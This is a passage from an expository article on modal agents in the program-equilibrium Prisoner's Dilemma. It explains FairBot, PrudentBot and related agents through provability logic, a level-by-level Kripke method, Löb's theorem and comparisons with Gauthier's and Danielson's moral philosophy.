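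To apply these theorems to a match between two rank-0 agents, one substitutes the rule for Y(X) into the rule for X(Y). For two FairBots, X(Y) ↔ □Y(X) and Y(X) ↔ □X(Y) combine into X(Y) ↔ □□X(Y). The unique solution is ⊤, so they cooperate. If the agents have a higher rank, one first solves their matches against the simpler agents and then substitutes the results. Barasz and colleagues prove that this works at every rank, so the formulas of any two modal agents determine exactly one result for their match. The programming language, the way of encoding programs as numbers and the method of self-reference make no difference. Van der Hoek and colleagues' search for self-consistent outcomes could not guarantee a unique result.

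Some PA+n can always prove the result of a match between two modal agents, but this is not guaranteed for agents in general. For example, suppose an agent cooperates if PA+ω, the system with the axioms of every PA+n, is consistent. No PA+n can prove that this agent cooperates, and if PA is sound, none can prove that it defects.

### The level method

When the formulas are long, it is easier to compute the agents' actions at a series of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, than to solve the equations by substitution. The levels form a simple *Kripke model*, a collection of imagined situations with a rule for evaluating □ in each. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* uses such models to settle matches and compares them to truth tables, which show whether a formula of ordinary logic is a tautology without anyone having to find a proof.

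The method has four steps:

1. Write down the rules for both players. If a rule refers to a simpler agent, also write down the rules for the opponent's match against that agent, and continue until no new matches appear.
2. At level 0, count every boxed formula as true, and use the rules to find each agent's action.
3. At each later level n, count □φ as true if φ is true at all the levels below n, and otherwise as false. Use the rules again to find the actions.
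4. Stop when every boxed formula has the same truth value as at the level before. The actions at that level are the ones the agents really take.

Step 3 is never circular, because every letter is inside a box and so the actions at level n depend only on what happened at lower levels. If a rule had no box, as in X(Z) ↔ Z(X), we would need to know the opponent's action at level n to work out X's action at the same level.

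The calculation always ends. Once a boxed formula becomes false, it stays false, because the level that made it false is also below every later level. So if the rules contain ten different boxed formulas, counting those inside other boxes, values can change at ten levels at most. Each level's values follow from those of the level before, so once no boxed formula changes value from one level to the next, none changes at any later level.

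### Three matches

When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates at a level if the other has cooperated at all lower levels. There are no levels below 0, so both cooperate at level 0. Both therefore cooperate at level 1, and likewise at every higher level.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot₁ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot₂ | C | C | C | C |

Every boxed formula is true at level 0, so both agents cooperate there. Both boxed formulas are still true at level 1, so the calculation can stop, and the agents cooperate at all later levels too. No step requires a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

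DefectBot's formula is ⊥, so it defects at every level. FairBot still cooperates with it at level 0, because FairBot cooperates whenever its boxed formula is true, and that formula is true there.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |

From level 1 on, DefectBot has defected at a lower level, so FairBot defects and the result is mutual defection. Solving the equation, as on Arbital, gives the same answer: FairBot cooperates if and only if □⊥ holds, which is false if PA is consistent.

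CooperateBot's formula is ⊤, so FairBot never reaches a level with a defection below it.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |

FairBot's row is the same as in its match against another FairBot.

The method also works for a match between FairBot and CupodBot, whose actions depend on each other in opposite ways. At each level, FairBot cooperates if CupodBot has cooperated at all lower levels, and CupodBot defects if FairBot has defected at all lower levels.

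| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| CupodBot | D | C | C | C |

At level 0, both conditions hold because there are no lower levels, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From level 1 on, FairBot defects because CupodBot defected at level 0, and CupodBot cooperates because FairBot cooperated at level 0. The longer argument about missing proofs gives the same result.

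### Why the settled actions are the real ones

At level 0, even □⊥ is true, so level 0 represents a situation in which PA proves a contradiction and therefore proves everything. Higher levels represent situations in which more of the systems PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on are consistent.

| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) | true | false | false | false |
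| □□⊥ (PA+1 is inconsistent) | true | true | false | false |
| □□□⊥ (PA+2 is inconsistent) | true | true | true | false |

If PA is sound, all of these systems are consistent, so the real situation lies beyond every level in the table. In their forum post, Barasz and colleagues therefore evaluate outcomes by assuming that PA is consistent, that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If an agent's action stays the same from some level on, the agent takes that action in the real situation.

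The first step in turning this picture into a proof is to check that every theorem of GL is true at every level. The only difficult case is Löb's axiom, which amounts to ordinary mathematical induction on the levels. Suppose □(□p → p) is true at level n. Then at each level below n, p is true if it is true at all levels below that one. So p is true at level 0, which has no levels below it, and therefore at level 1, and so on up to level n − 1. This makes □p true at level n.

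By the fixed-point theorem, GL proves that the solution of a match satisfies the match's equation. The equation therefore holds at every level, and the solution takes the values that the method computes.

The last part of the proof shows that the action an agent settles on in the levels is the one it actually takes. If a formula without letters, such as the solution of a match, is true at every level, then GL proves it. Suppose that an agent cooperates from level 1 on, and let ψ be the statement that it cooperates. The formula ¬□⊥ → ψ is true at level 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and at every later level because ψ is true there. So GL proves the formula, and PA does too. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves ψ, and since PA+1 is sound, the agent does cooperate. The same argument with PA+n works for any action, cooperation or defection, that settles at level n.

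A table therefore also shows how strong a system one needs to prove the result. FairBot cooperates with its copy from level 0, so PA proves that it does. It defects against DefectBot only from level 1, so the proof needs PA+1. In the discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the poster was surprised that proving an agent of this type defects against DefectBot requires assuming consistency.

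The lowest levels can change the result of a match even though they represent situations that never occur. For example, the agent with the formula □p ∧ ¬□⊥ cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Its rule differs from FairBot's only if PA is inconsistent, yet it defects against its own copy. At level 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so both copies defect. This makes □p false at every later level, so they keep defecting. PA cannot prove that the agent cooperates without also proving that PA is consistent.

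### When two agents count as the same

Formulas that look different can define the same agent. *Is there only one FairBot?*, another forum post, points out that Slepnev's condition is equivalent to FairBot's, which can be seen by comparing them level by level. Slepnev's program cooperates at a level if the two players' actions have matched at all lower levels. It therefore cooperates up to and including the first level where its opponent defects. The actions differ there, so it defects at every later level. FairBot does the same. The post finds that the condition in Payor's lemma, which has a simpler proof of cooperation, also reduces to FairBot's.

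The post asks whether FairBot is the only rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy. According to a comment on the post, worked out with help from the language model Claude, the answer depends on the agent's formula. Among agents whose formulas have no box inside another box, FairBot is the only one. Assuming PA is sound, such an agent can distinguish only three cases: PA proves that the opponent cooperates, PA proves that it defects, or PA proves neither. An unexploitable agent must defect in the last two cases, since an opponent about which PA proves nothing might be a defector. If it also defects in the first case, it never really cooperates with anyone. If it cooperates in the first case, its formula is either □p, which is FairBot's, or □p ∧ ¬□⊥, which makes it defect against its own copy.

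Nested boxes give more agents that cooperate with their copies and cannot be exploited. The agent with the formula □□p cooperates with its copy at every level. It is also unexploitable if PA is sound, because a proof that PA proves the opponent cooperates then means that PA does prove it, and so the opponent does cooperate. At level 1, however, this agent cooperates with DefectBot, while FairBot defects.

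| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with formula □□p | C | C | D | D |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |

Both agents defect, but PA+1 can prove this only for FairBot. PrudentBot relies on PA+1 for this check, so it cooperates with FairBot and defects against the agent with the formula □□p.

Barasz and colleagues call two agents *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that one cooperates exactly when the other does. They prove that a modal agent X takes the same action against behaviourally equivalent opponents. X's action depends on an opponent only through statements about what the opponent does against X and against some simpler agents. If two opponents are behaviourally equivalent, PA proves that each of these statements about one is equivalent to the same statement about the other, so X's formula gives the same result for both.

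CliqueBot fails this test. The altered copy of Howard's program that still carries the original's stored quotation cooperates with the original and defects against everything else, just as the original does. The two are therefore behaviourally equivalent, but the original cooperates with itself and defects against the altered copy. Because CliqueBot treats two equivalent opponents differently, it is not a modal agent, and no formula of GL can describe its rule.

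Equivalence is a strict requirement, because "every opponent" includes opponents that are not modal agents. Two FairBots written in different programming languages are not equivalent. If an opponent cooperates only with the exact text of the first FairBot, the first will cooperate with it and the second will defect. Against modal agents, the two FairBots always get the same results, because only their formulas matter in those matches.

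### Checking the theory by machine

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the original paper, wrote a program that takes two reasonably simple modal agents and computes the outcome of their match. It provided an additional check on the paper's results. Such a program can confirm that FairBot cooperates with its copy, but because it handles one pair of agents at a time, it cannot confirm a claim about all modal agents, such as the theorem that every match has a unique result. It may also contain mistakes.

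Proof assistants such as Lean can check general claims by verifying the steps of a written proof. Bilotta, Maggesi and colleagues (2024) built an automatic prover for GL inside the proof assistant HOL Light. Given a formula, it either proves it in GL or finds a countermodel, a situation in which the formula is false. For □p → p, level 0 with p false is a countermodel, because □p is true there and p is not. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a Lean development that includes a proof of Solovay's theorem, the result that GL contains exactly the general laws of provability that PA can prove.

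ModalAgents (2026), Berns's Lean formalisation of the modal agents, is part of a library called Formalized Agent Foundations. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own. They report that its agents can use proofs of any length, as in the theory described here. ModalAgents does not run the agents as programs or measure the length of their proofs. Duclaux and colleagues' own Lean development adds limits on proof length.

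## How can an agent defect against unconditional cooperators and keep its peers?

FairBot gets only 2 against CooperateBot because it searches only for a proof of cooperation. An obvious fix is to look first for a chance to exploit the opponent. A commenter on the forum post by Barasz and colleagues proposed an agent that first searches for a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates while the agent defects. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise it applies FairBot's test.

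This agent exploits CooperateBot but loses FairBot's cooperation. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates, and the agent cooperates only if its search for a chance to exploit fails. PA would have to prove that one of its own searches fails, which it cannot do without proving its own consistency. The agent also defects against a copy of itself. At level 0 every search succeeds, so both copies defect. From level 1 on, FairBot's test fails for each copy because the other defected at level 0.

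Barasz and colleagues went through a similar stage. Masquerade, an earlier agent by LaVictoire, did almost everything they wanted but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. They found a better agent, PrudentBot, only after Barasz and Herreshoff had written their program for computing matches.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if X passes two tests, and otherwise defects:

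- The cooperation test: PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The DefectBot test: PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

As a modal formula, the rule is:

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

The second box expresses provability in PA+1 because it has ¬□⊥ as a premise inside it. PrudentBot reasons from X's source code about what X would do against DefectBot, which takes no part in the match. FairBot passes this test and CooperateBot fails it.

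Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and defects against CooperateBot.

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that the opponent cooperates with it. An opponent written to be hard to analyze gains nothing, since PrudentBot defects unless it finds both required proofs.

For the match with FairBot, recall that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test. Only the cooperation test is left, and in PA the two agents' rules reduce to

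PrudentBot(FairBot) ↔ □FairBot(PrudentBot)

FairBot(PrudentBot) ↔ □PrudentBot(FairBot)

Two FairBots written by different programmers satisfy the same pair of equations, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

Against its own copy, PrudentBot first has to establish how PrudentBot treats DefectBot:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects against PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so PA+1 proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot.
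3. DefectBot therefore fails the cooperation test, and PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.
4. PA can check the proof in step 3, so PA proves that PrudentBot's copy passes the DefectBot test.
5. Let φ be "PrudentBot cooperates with its copy". With the DefectBot test settled, PA proves φ ↔ □φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's cooperation test but fails the test that requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1 is sound. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

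Two PrudentBots also form a program equilibrium, by the same argument as for two FairBots.

### The matches level by level

At a given level, X passes the cooperation test if it cooperates with PrudentBot at every lower level. It passes the DefectBot test if it defects against DefectBot at every lower level except level 0. Level 0 doesn't count because ¬□⊥ is false there, so the formula inside the second box is true whatever X does.

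Here is the match against CooperateBot.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation test | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| DefectBot test | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| PrudentBot | C | C | D | D |
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |

PrudentBot still cooperates with CooperateBot at level 1, where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. Because PA+1 is inconsistent there, it proves everything, including that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot correctly defects only from level 2 onward, so proving that it exploits CooperateBot requires PA+2.

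To work out the match between two copies, we also need PrudentBot's match against DefectBot.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| DefectBot test, applied to a copy of PrudentBot | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| PrudentBot against its copy | C | C | C | C |

PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where every proof search succeeds. The test for whether an opponent defects against DefectBot ignores that level, so a copy of PrudentBot passes it at every level. The copy also passes the cooperation test at every level, because neither copy ever defects against the other.

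### Why the DefectBot test needs a stronger system

If a programmer simplifies PrudentBot by using PA for both tests, the DefectBot test also covers level 0, and the result is very different.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified agent against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| DefectBot test, applied to a copy | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Simplified agent against its copy | C | D | D | D |

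The simplified agent defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this because it cannot prove that the agent's search fails. Two copies of the agent therefore defect against each other, since neither can prove that the other defects against DefectBot.

The simplified agent in fact defects against every modal agent, so in those matches it is no better than DefectBot. According to a comment under the post by Barasz and colleagues, if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with some opponent, then PA cannot prove that it defects against any other. This is because every boxed formula is true at level 0, and all the letters in a modal agent's formula are inside boxes, so the agent takes the same action at that level against everyone. To pass both of the simplified agent's tests, a modal agent would have to cooperate with one opponent and defect against another at level 0.

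Raising both tests to PA+1 doesn't help. The agent then cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, because its cooperation test now ignores level 0 too. Its DefectBot test still ignores only level 0, so the cooperation at level 1 makes its copy fail that test from level 2 on. PrudentBot needs a gap between the two systems, so that the one that checks for defection can prove the other consistent. Barasz and colleagues note that a wider gap also works and brings in more cooperators. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether the design works when proofs are limited in length.

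### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

The DefectBot test looks clumsy because it makes the result of a match between PrudentBot and its opponent depend on a third program that neither of them is playing. Barasz and colleagues also found it "a bit clunky", and asked whether a carefully built agent of rank 0, which refers to no agent but its opponent, could do the same job. They proved that it could not. If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

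The proof is short. Let φ be X's formula, whose only letter stands for "the opponent cooperates with X".

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA proves X(CooperateBot) ↔ φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with it, so PA proves X(FairBot) ↔ φ(□X(FairBot)).
3. By assumption PA proves X(FairBot), so by necessitation it proves □X(FairBot). Inside PA, then, □X(FairBot) is equivalent to ⊤.
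4. Replacing □X(FairBot) with ⊤ in step 2 gives X(FairBot) ↔ φ(⊤).
5. By steps 1 and 4, PA proves X(FairBot) ↔ X(CooperateBot), and since it proves the left side, it proves the right side too.

FairBot cooperates with X only if PA *proves* that X cooperates with FairBot, so assuming such a proof excludes no agent that FairBot cooperates with. Every rank-0 agent that FairBot cooperates with therefore also cooperates with CooperateBot.

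A rank-0 agent X can only examine how its opponent acts towards X. Once FairBot provably cooperates with X, it acts towards X exactly as CooperateBot does, and the two differ only in how they treat other agents. PrudentBot can tell them apart because its formula also includes the opponent's action against DefectBot, and only CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot.

### A design without a third party

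The theorem only forbids a rank-0 agent from both exploiting CooperateBot and cooperating with FairBot. It doesn't forbid one that exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copy. There is some reason to want such an agent, because PrudentBot tests how its opponent would act if DefectBot took PrudentBot's place, which never happens. If the opponent is a real machine with interests beyond this one game, PrudentBot may learn little from its response to that imagined match.

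One design uses a weak proof system and a strong one, for example PA and PA+1, and applies both to the same statement, that the opponent cooperates with the agent:

1. If the weak system proves the statement, defect.
2. Otherwise, if the strong system proves it, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

With p for the opponent's cooperation, the formula is ¬□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p), so the agent cooperates when PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates and PA does not. The agent defects against an unconditional cooperator because PA can already prove that it cooperates. A peer's cooperation depends on the failure of a proof search, which only PA+1 can prove. The agent is unexploitable if PA is sound, since it never cooperates without a PA+1 proof that the opponent does.

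At level 0 both boxes are true, so the agent defects. At each later level it cooperates if the opponent defected at level 0 and has cooperated at every level since. Its matches have the following results.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-system agent against its copy | D | C | C | C |
| Two-system agent against CooperateBot | D | D | D | D |
| Two-system agent against DefectBot | D | C | D | D |
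| Two-system agent against FairBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against the two-system agent | C | D | D | D |

The agent cooperates with its copy, which is possible only because it defects at level 0. That defection prevents PA from proving that the copy cooperates. This distinguishes the copy from CooperateBot, which PA can prove cooperates.

The same defection prevents cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the agent cooperates. No such proof exists, so both agents defect and get a payoff of 1 each. Giving FairBot a stronger system doesn't help. If a FairBot that used PA+5 found a proof that the two-system agent cooperates, PA could check that proof and so prove that this FairBot cooperates. The agent would then find that proof in its weak system and defect.

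Two agents of this design can fail to cooperate if their programmers chose different pairs of systems. Each agent's strong system has to prove that the other's weak search fails. If one agent uses PA and PA+1 and the other uses PA+1 and PA+2, they defect against each other, because PA+1 cannot prove that a search in PA+1 fails.

The payoffs show what each design gains and loses. Each number is the payoff to the agent at the head of the column.

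| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot | Two-system agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-system agent | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Is it FairBot's fault?

A commenter under the post by Barasz and colleagues proposed an agent that looks quite different. It defects if PA proves a contradiction. Otherwise, it cooperates if PA proves that both players will make the same choice, and defects if not. This adds a consistency check to the start of Slepnev's 2010 program. Slepnev's program is equivalent to FairBot, so the check might seem to make no practical difference.

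The check turns it into the two-system agent. It defects at level 0, where PA is inconsistent. After that, it cooperates as long as the two players' actions have matched at all lower levels, so the opponent must have defected at level 0 and cooperated ever since. This is the two-system agent's condition for cooperating, so it also exploits CooperateBot but loses FairBot's cooperation.

Another commenter pointed out the loss, citing the theorem about rank-0 agents. The proposer accepted that it was a problem but was not sure whose, writing, "After all, one can equally say that they defect against FairBot." The best reply to FairBot is to cooperate if its proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof of anything and cooperate with everyone, so the best reply would be to defect, as it is against CooperateBot. The proposed agent acts correctly in both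 cases. But FairBot cannot prove that its own system is consistent, so it cannot rule out the case in which the agent defects, and it does not cooperate. On this view, the agent loses FairBot's cooperation because of what it would do in a case that will never arise.

One reply agreed that this was an interesting view but said a good decision theory should achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. A third commenter asked why, since the source-code game has infinitely many equilibria in which both players get 2, and equilibrium theory gives no reason to favor those that involve FairBot.

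The theorem shows that a rank-0 agent cannot both exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot, so a programmer has to give up one of those aims or give up rank 0. PrudentBot gives up rank 0 and achieves both aims, with one reference to a third program. The case for keeping FairBot as a peer is that its rule is about the simplest one that makes cooperation conditional, so other programmers are likely to submit it or something equivalent. That is a guess about the other entrants. If they were all two-system agents, PrudentBot would score 1 in every match while they scored 2 with each other.

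### Should an agent exploit CooperateBot at all?

All of this effort raises an agent's payoff from 2 to 3 at the expense of a program that harms nobody. Barasz and colleagues use the example of the cold virus to remove the reader's qualms, but they admit that it is artificial and facetious. They add that cold viruses actually stay mild because a host in bed spreads them less. Their serious point is that agents in the world are not labeled. Things as different as viruses and governments show signs of pursuing goals. With a suitable story about what each *could* have done, almost any of them becomes a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that tried to repay them all would never finish.

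The example of staying at home with a cold supports exploiting things that neither respond to us nor matter to us, but it does not justify exploiting a trusting person. Staying at home is easy to approve of partly because it protects one's friends, and few people who approve think of it as taking advantage of the virus. Barasz and colleagues also name two changes that would alter their own verdict. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it. If one cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. They remark that both conditions are far more likely to hold for human beings than for viruses.

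One can also accept the payoffs but question whether exploitation benefits the agent. A commenter under the post by Barasz and colleagues described a series of agents that begins with CooperateBot. Each later agent simulates its opponent playing against the agent before it, then copies what the opponent did. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the next agent defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects in return, which makes the agent after that defect too, and so on through the series. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so every agent in the series cooperates with FairBot.

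Against CooperateBot alone, PrudentBot scores 3 points and FairBot scores 2. After each also plays the next agent in the series, both have 4 points. Over the first five agents, PrudentBot scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 points and FairBot scores 10. The commenter argued that an agent can secure mutual cooperation with the later agents in the series by accepting a worse result than it could get against one of the earlier ones.

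The reply was that this matters only if such imitators are more common than plain CooperateBots, which occur naturally, while somebody has to build an imitator on purpose. This seems right, but it makes the answer depend on which opponents an agent will meet, and imitators are plausible in a contest between programs written for the occasion. The commenter agreed that it is best to defect against CooperateBot itself, but answered that an agent facing an imitator far up the series should seriously consider that it is being simulated, in which case its choice decides how the next imitator treats it. Another argument in the same discussion supports defecting against CooperateBots on evolutionary grounds, because a population that tolerates them will accumulate them, and DefectBots can then exploit them.

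### Gauthier and Danielson

Philosophers debated this question before anyone had defined FairBot. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational self-interest. An ordinary maximiser defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and if others can tell what sort of player it is, they defect against it. Gauthier recommended becoming a "constrained maximiser". As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards those who share that disposition, because this brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with them. Once someone has the disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

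Peter Danielson agreed with much of this and thought that Gauthier's agent was too generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the two rules side by side:

- Constrained maximisation: cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did, and otherwise defect.
- Reciprocal cooperation: cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did *and would defect if you did not*, and otherwise defect.

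An unconditional cooperator satisfies Gauthier's condition, so the constrained maximiser cooperates with it and gets 2. The unconditional cooperator fails the condition Danielson added, so the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 3. According to the same entry, the two agents do equally well against unconditional defectors, their own copies and each other. FairBot and PrudentBot also differ only against unconditional cooperators.

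Gauthier's moral theory protects the unconditional cooperator as the Encyclopedia states it, but may not as MacIntosh does. In MacIntosh's version, constrained maximisers owe moral treatment to those who are "similarly disposed", and someone who cooperates with everybody, including cheats, is arguably not disposed in the same way as someone who cooperates only with cooperators.

Danielson set out his alternative in a review of Gauthier's book and credited the idea behind it to Nigel Howard (not the J. V. Howard of the BASIC program). Nigel Howard had studied a hierarchy of games built on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game one level up, Column picks a policy instead of a move: always cooperate, always defect, copy Row, or do the opposite of Row. In the next game up, Row picks a response to each of those four policies. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in that game. Column copies Row, and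 Row cooperates with a copier but defects against the other three policies, including "always cooperate". This makes Row a reciprocal cooperator, but the players have different roles, and the theory doesn't determine who gets which.

Danielson (1988), in *The Visible Hand of Morality*, wanted agents that could all follow the same principle, which led him to the regress that defeats simulating programs. He avoided it by using Prolog, a programming language in which a program can look up its own rules and those of others without running them. A player follows his principle of "Selfsame Co-operation" if its program contains a rule to cooperate with the other player on condition that the other follows the principle too. Looking up a rule takes one step, so the regress never starts. But the method relies on finding a rule of the right form, and it is hard to see how it would recognise the same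 policy written differently, a problem it shares with CliqueBot.

In a note to the review, Danielson wrote that nobody had yet tested reciprocal cooperation against the "unexpected deviousness" that tournaments bring out, and he invited readers to contact him if they wanted to take part in one. He also mentioned that he had argued for the more generous rule in repeated games. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, went on to build agents that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. He attributes the reciprocal cooperators' advantage to their exploiting more tolerant cooperators and so displacing them.

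The programs in these experiments were approximations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, neither rule makes clear what an agent should do when it meets its own copy, or whether it would move at all. Danielson found versions that cooperate with themselves, but some pairings of such programs still run forever. Modal agents don't have this problem, because every match between them has exactly one result.

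However, the two rules are hard to express in provability logic, because both contain the phrase "would cooperate if you did" and the logic has only the plain conditional →, which counts as true whenever its first part is false. Let c be "I cooperate" and z be "the opponent cooperates". The natural translation of Gauthier's rule is to cooperate if PA proves c → z, and that of Danielson's is to cooperate if PA proves both c → z and ¬c → ¬z. Level by level, each of these agents cooperates up to and including the first level at which the opponent defects, and defects from then on. FairBot does the same, so both translations produce FairBot and fail to capture the disagreement between Gauthier and Danielson.

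Danielson's added clause does not rule out cooperating with CooperateBot if it is read as a material implication. A commenter under the post by Barasz and colleagues proposed an agent with a similar condition and expected it to defect against CooperateBot, but a reply explained why it would not. If the agent cooperates, then "if I defect, CooperateBot defects" is true simply because the agent does not defect, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the condition and so cooperate. Danielson meant a counterfactual, a claim about what the opponent would do if the agent acted differently. The participants in the discussion disagreed about whether anyone has a good formal account of counterfactuals about the output of a fixed program.

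PrudentBot checks what the opponent does against DefectBot, a program that always defects, instead of what the opponent would do if PrudentBot itself defected. Because DefectBot really does defect, the condition can't be true merely because its premise is false. This substitute works when the opponent would treat a defecting PrudentBot as it treats DefectBot. But a program that defects only against the exact text of DefectBot passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2 when it could have defected and got 3.

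## Which opponents do these agents get wrong, and could any agent avoid it?

Hardly anyone would write a program that treats the exact text of DefectBot as a special case. But PrudentBot also defects against a more ordinary opponent, a FairBot that uses PA+1 instead of PA, so each agent gets 1 when it could have had 2. A small change to PrudentBot fixes this mistake, but any agent that avoids certain other mistakes makes different ones.

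### FairBots that use different proof systems

FairBots have no trouble with each other's choice of system. Suppose FairBot₁ looks for proofs in a system T₁ and FairBot₂ looks for proofs in T₂. Barasz and colleagues give a condition that is enough for the two to cooperate. There must be some system S, which neither program needs to use, such that:

- Löb's theorem applies to S.
- T₁ and T₂ each prove everything that S proves.
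- S can prove that they do.

Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The argument is the earlier one for two FairBots, carried out in S:

1. If S proves A ∧ B, then T₁ proves B and T₂ proves A.
2. Each FairBot then finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates, so A ∧ B is true.
3. S can follow steps 1 and 2, so S proves "if S proves A ∧ B, then A ∧ B".
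4. By Löb's theorem, S proves A ∧ B. T₁ and T₂ therefore prove it too, and both searches succeed.

For a FairBot that uses PA+3 and another that uses PA+8, S can be PA. Barasz and colleagues also give a stranger example, in which one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA+¬Con(PA), which has the opposite axiom, that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, and PA by itself proves that the FairBots cooperate.

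The condition guarantees cooperation but not safety. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, since PA cannot prove its own consistency, but the added axiom ¬Con(PA) is false. An opponent with the formula □⊥ cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, so it defects against everyone. PA+¬Con(PA) proves in one line that this opponent cooperates, so a FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) cooperates with it and gets 0.

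The two-system agent cooperates with far fewer peers. It defects if a weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates if only a strong system proves it. *Yet More Modal Combat*, the forum post that proposed this design, predicted that it would cooperate with any FairBot whose system is strong enough. A commenter noted that FairBot's system would at least have to prove the consistency of the agent's weak system, and felt that the design had "gone too far with defecting against people who obviously cooperate". We have already seen that a stronger FairBot does not help when the weak system is PA. The post also suggests much weaker systems, such as a version of Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of PA without induction, but these don't help either. If FairBot finds its proof, its search is a finite computation, which even Robinson arithmetic can verify. The weak system then proves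 that FairBot cooperates, so the agent defects.

### The peers that PrudentBot misses

PrudentBot's DefectBot test, which uses PA+1, causes the trouble with both stronger FairBots and the agent whose formula is □□p. At level n, the □□p agent's action depends on the opponent's actions only up to level n − 2, so it reacts to a defection one level later than FairBot does.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
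|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □□p agent against DefectBot | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot's DefectBot test | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| PrudentBot against the □□p agent | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| □□p agent against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The DefectBot test skips level 0 but includes level 1, where the □□p agent still cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects from level 2 on, and the □□p agent defects from level 4 on. Both get a payoff of 1, although neither would ever exploit the other.

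If PrudentBot's programmer replaces PA+1 with PA+2 in the second test, the test skips level 1 as well.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot test in PA+2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| PrudentBot against the □□p agent | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| □□p agent against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C | C |

The comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* that proposed the □□p agent also lists other unexploitable rank-0 agents that cooperate with their copies. They include agents with three or more boxes in front of p, and FairBot with PA+1 in place of PA. So FairBot is far from unique, and the original PrudentBot defects against all of these agents. The poster had hoped for a way to enumerate the agents that really differ, and suggested ordering them by the depth of nested boxes within each rank, then by rank.

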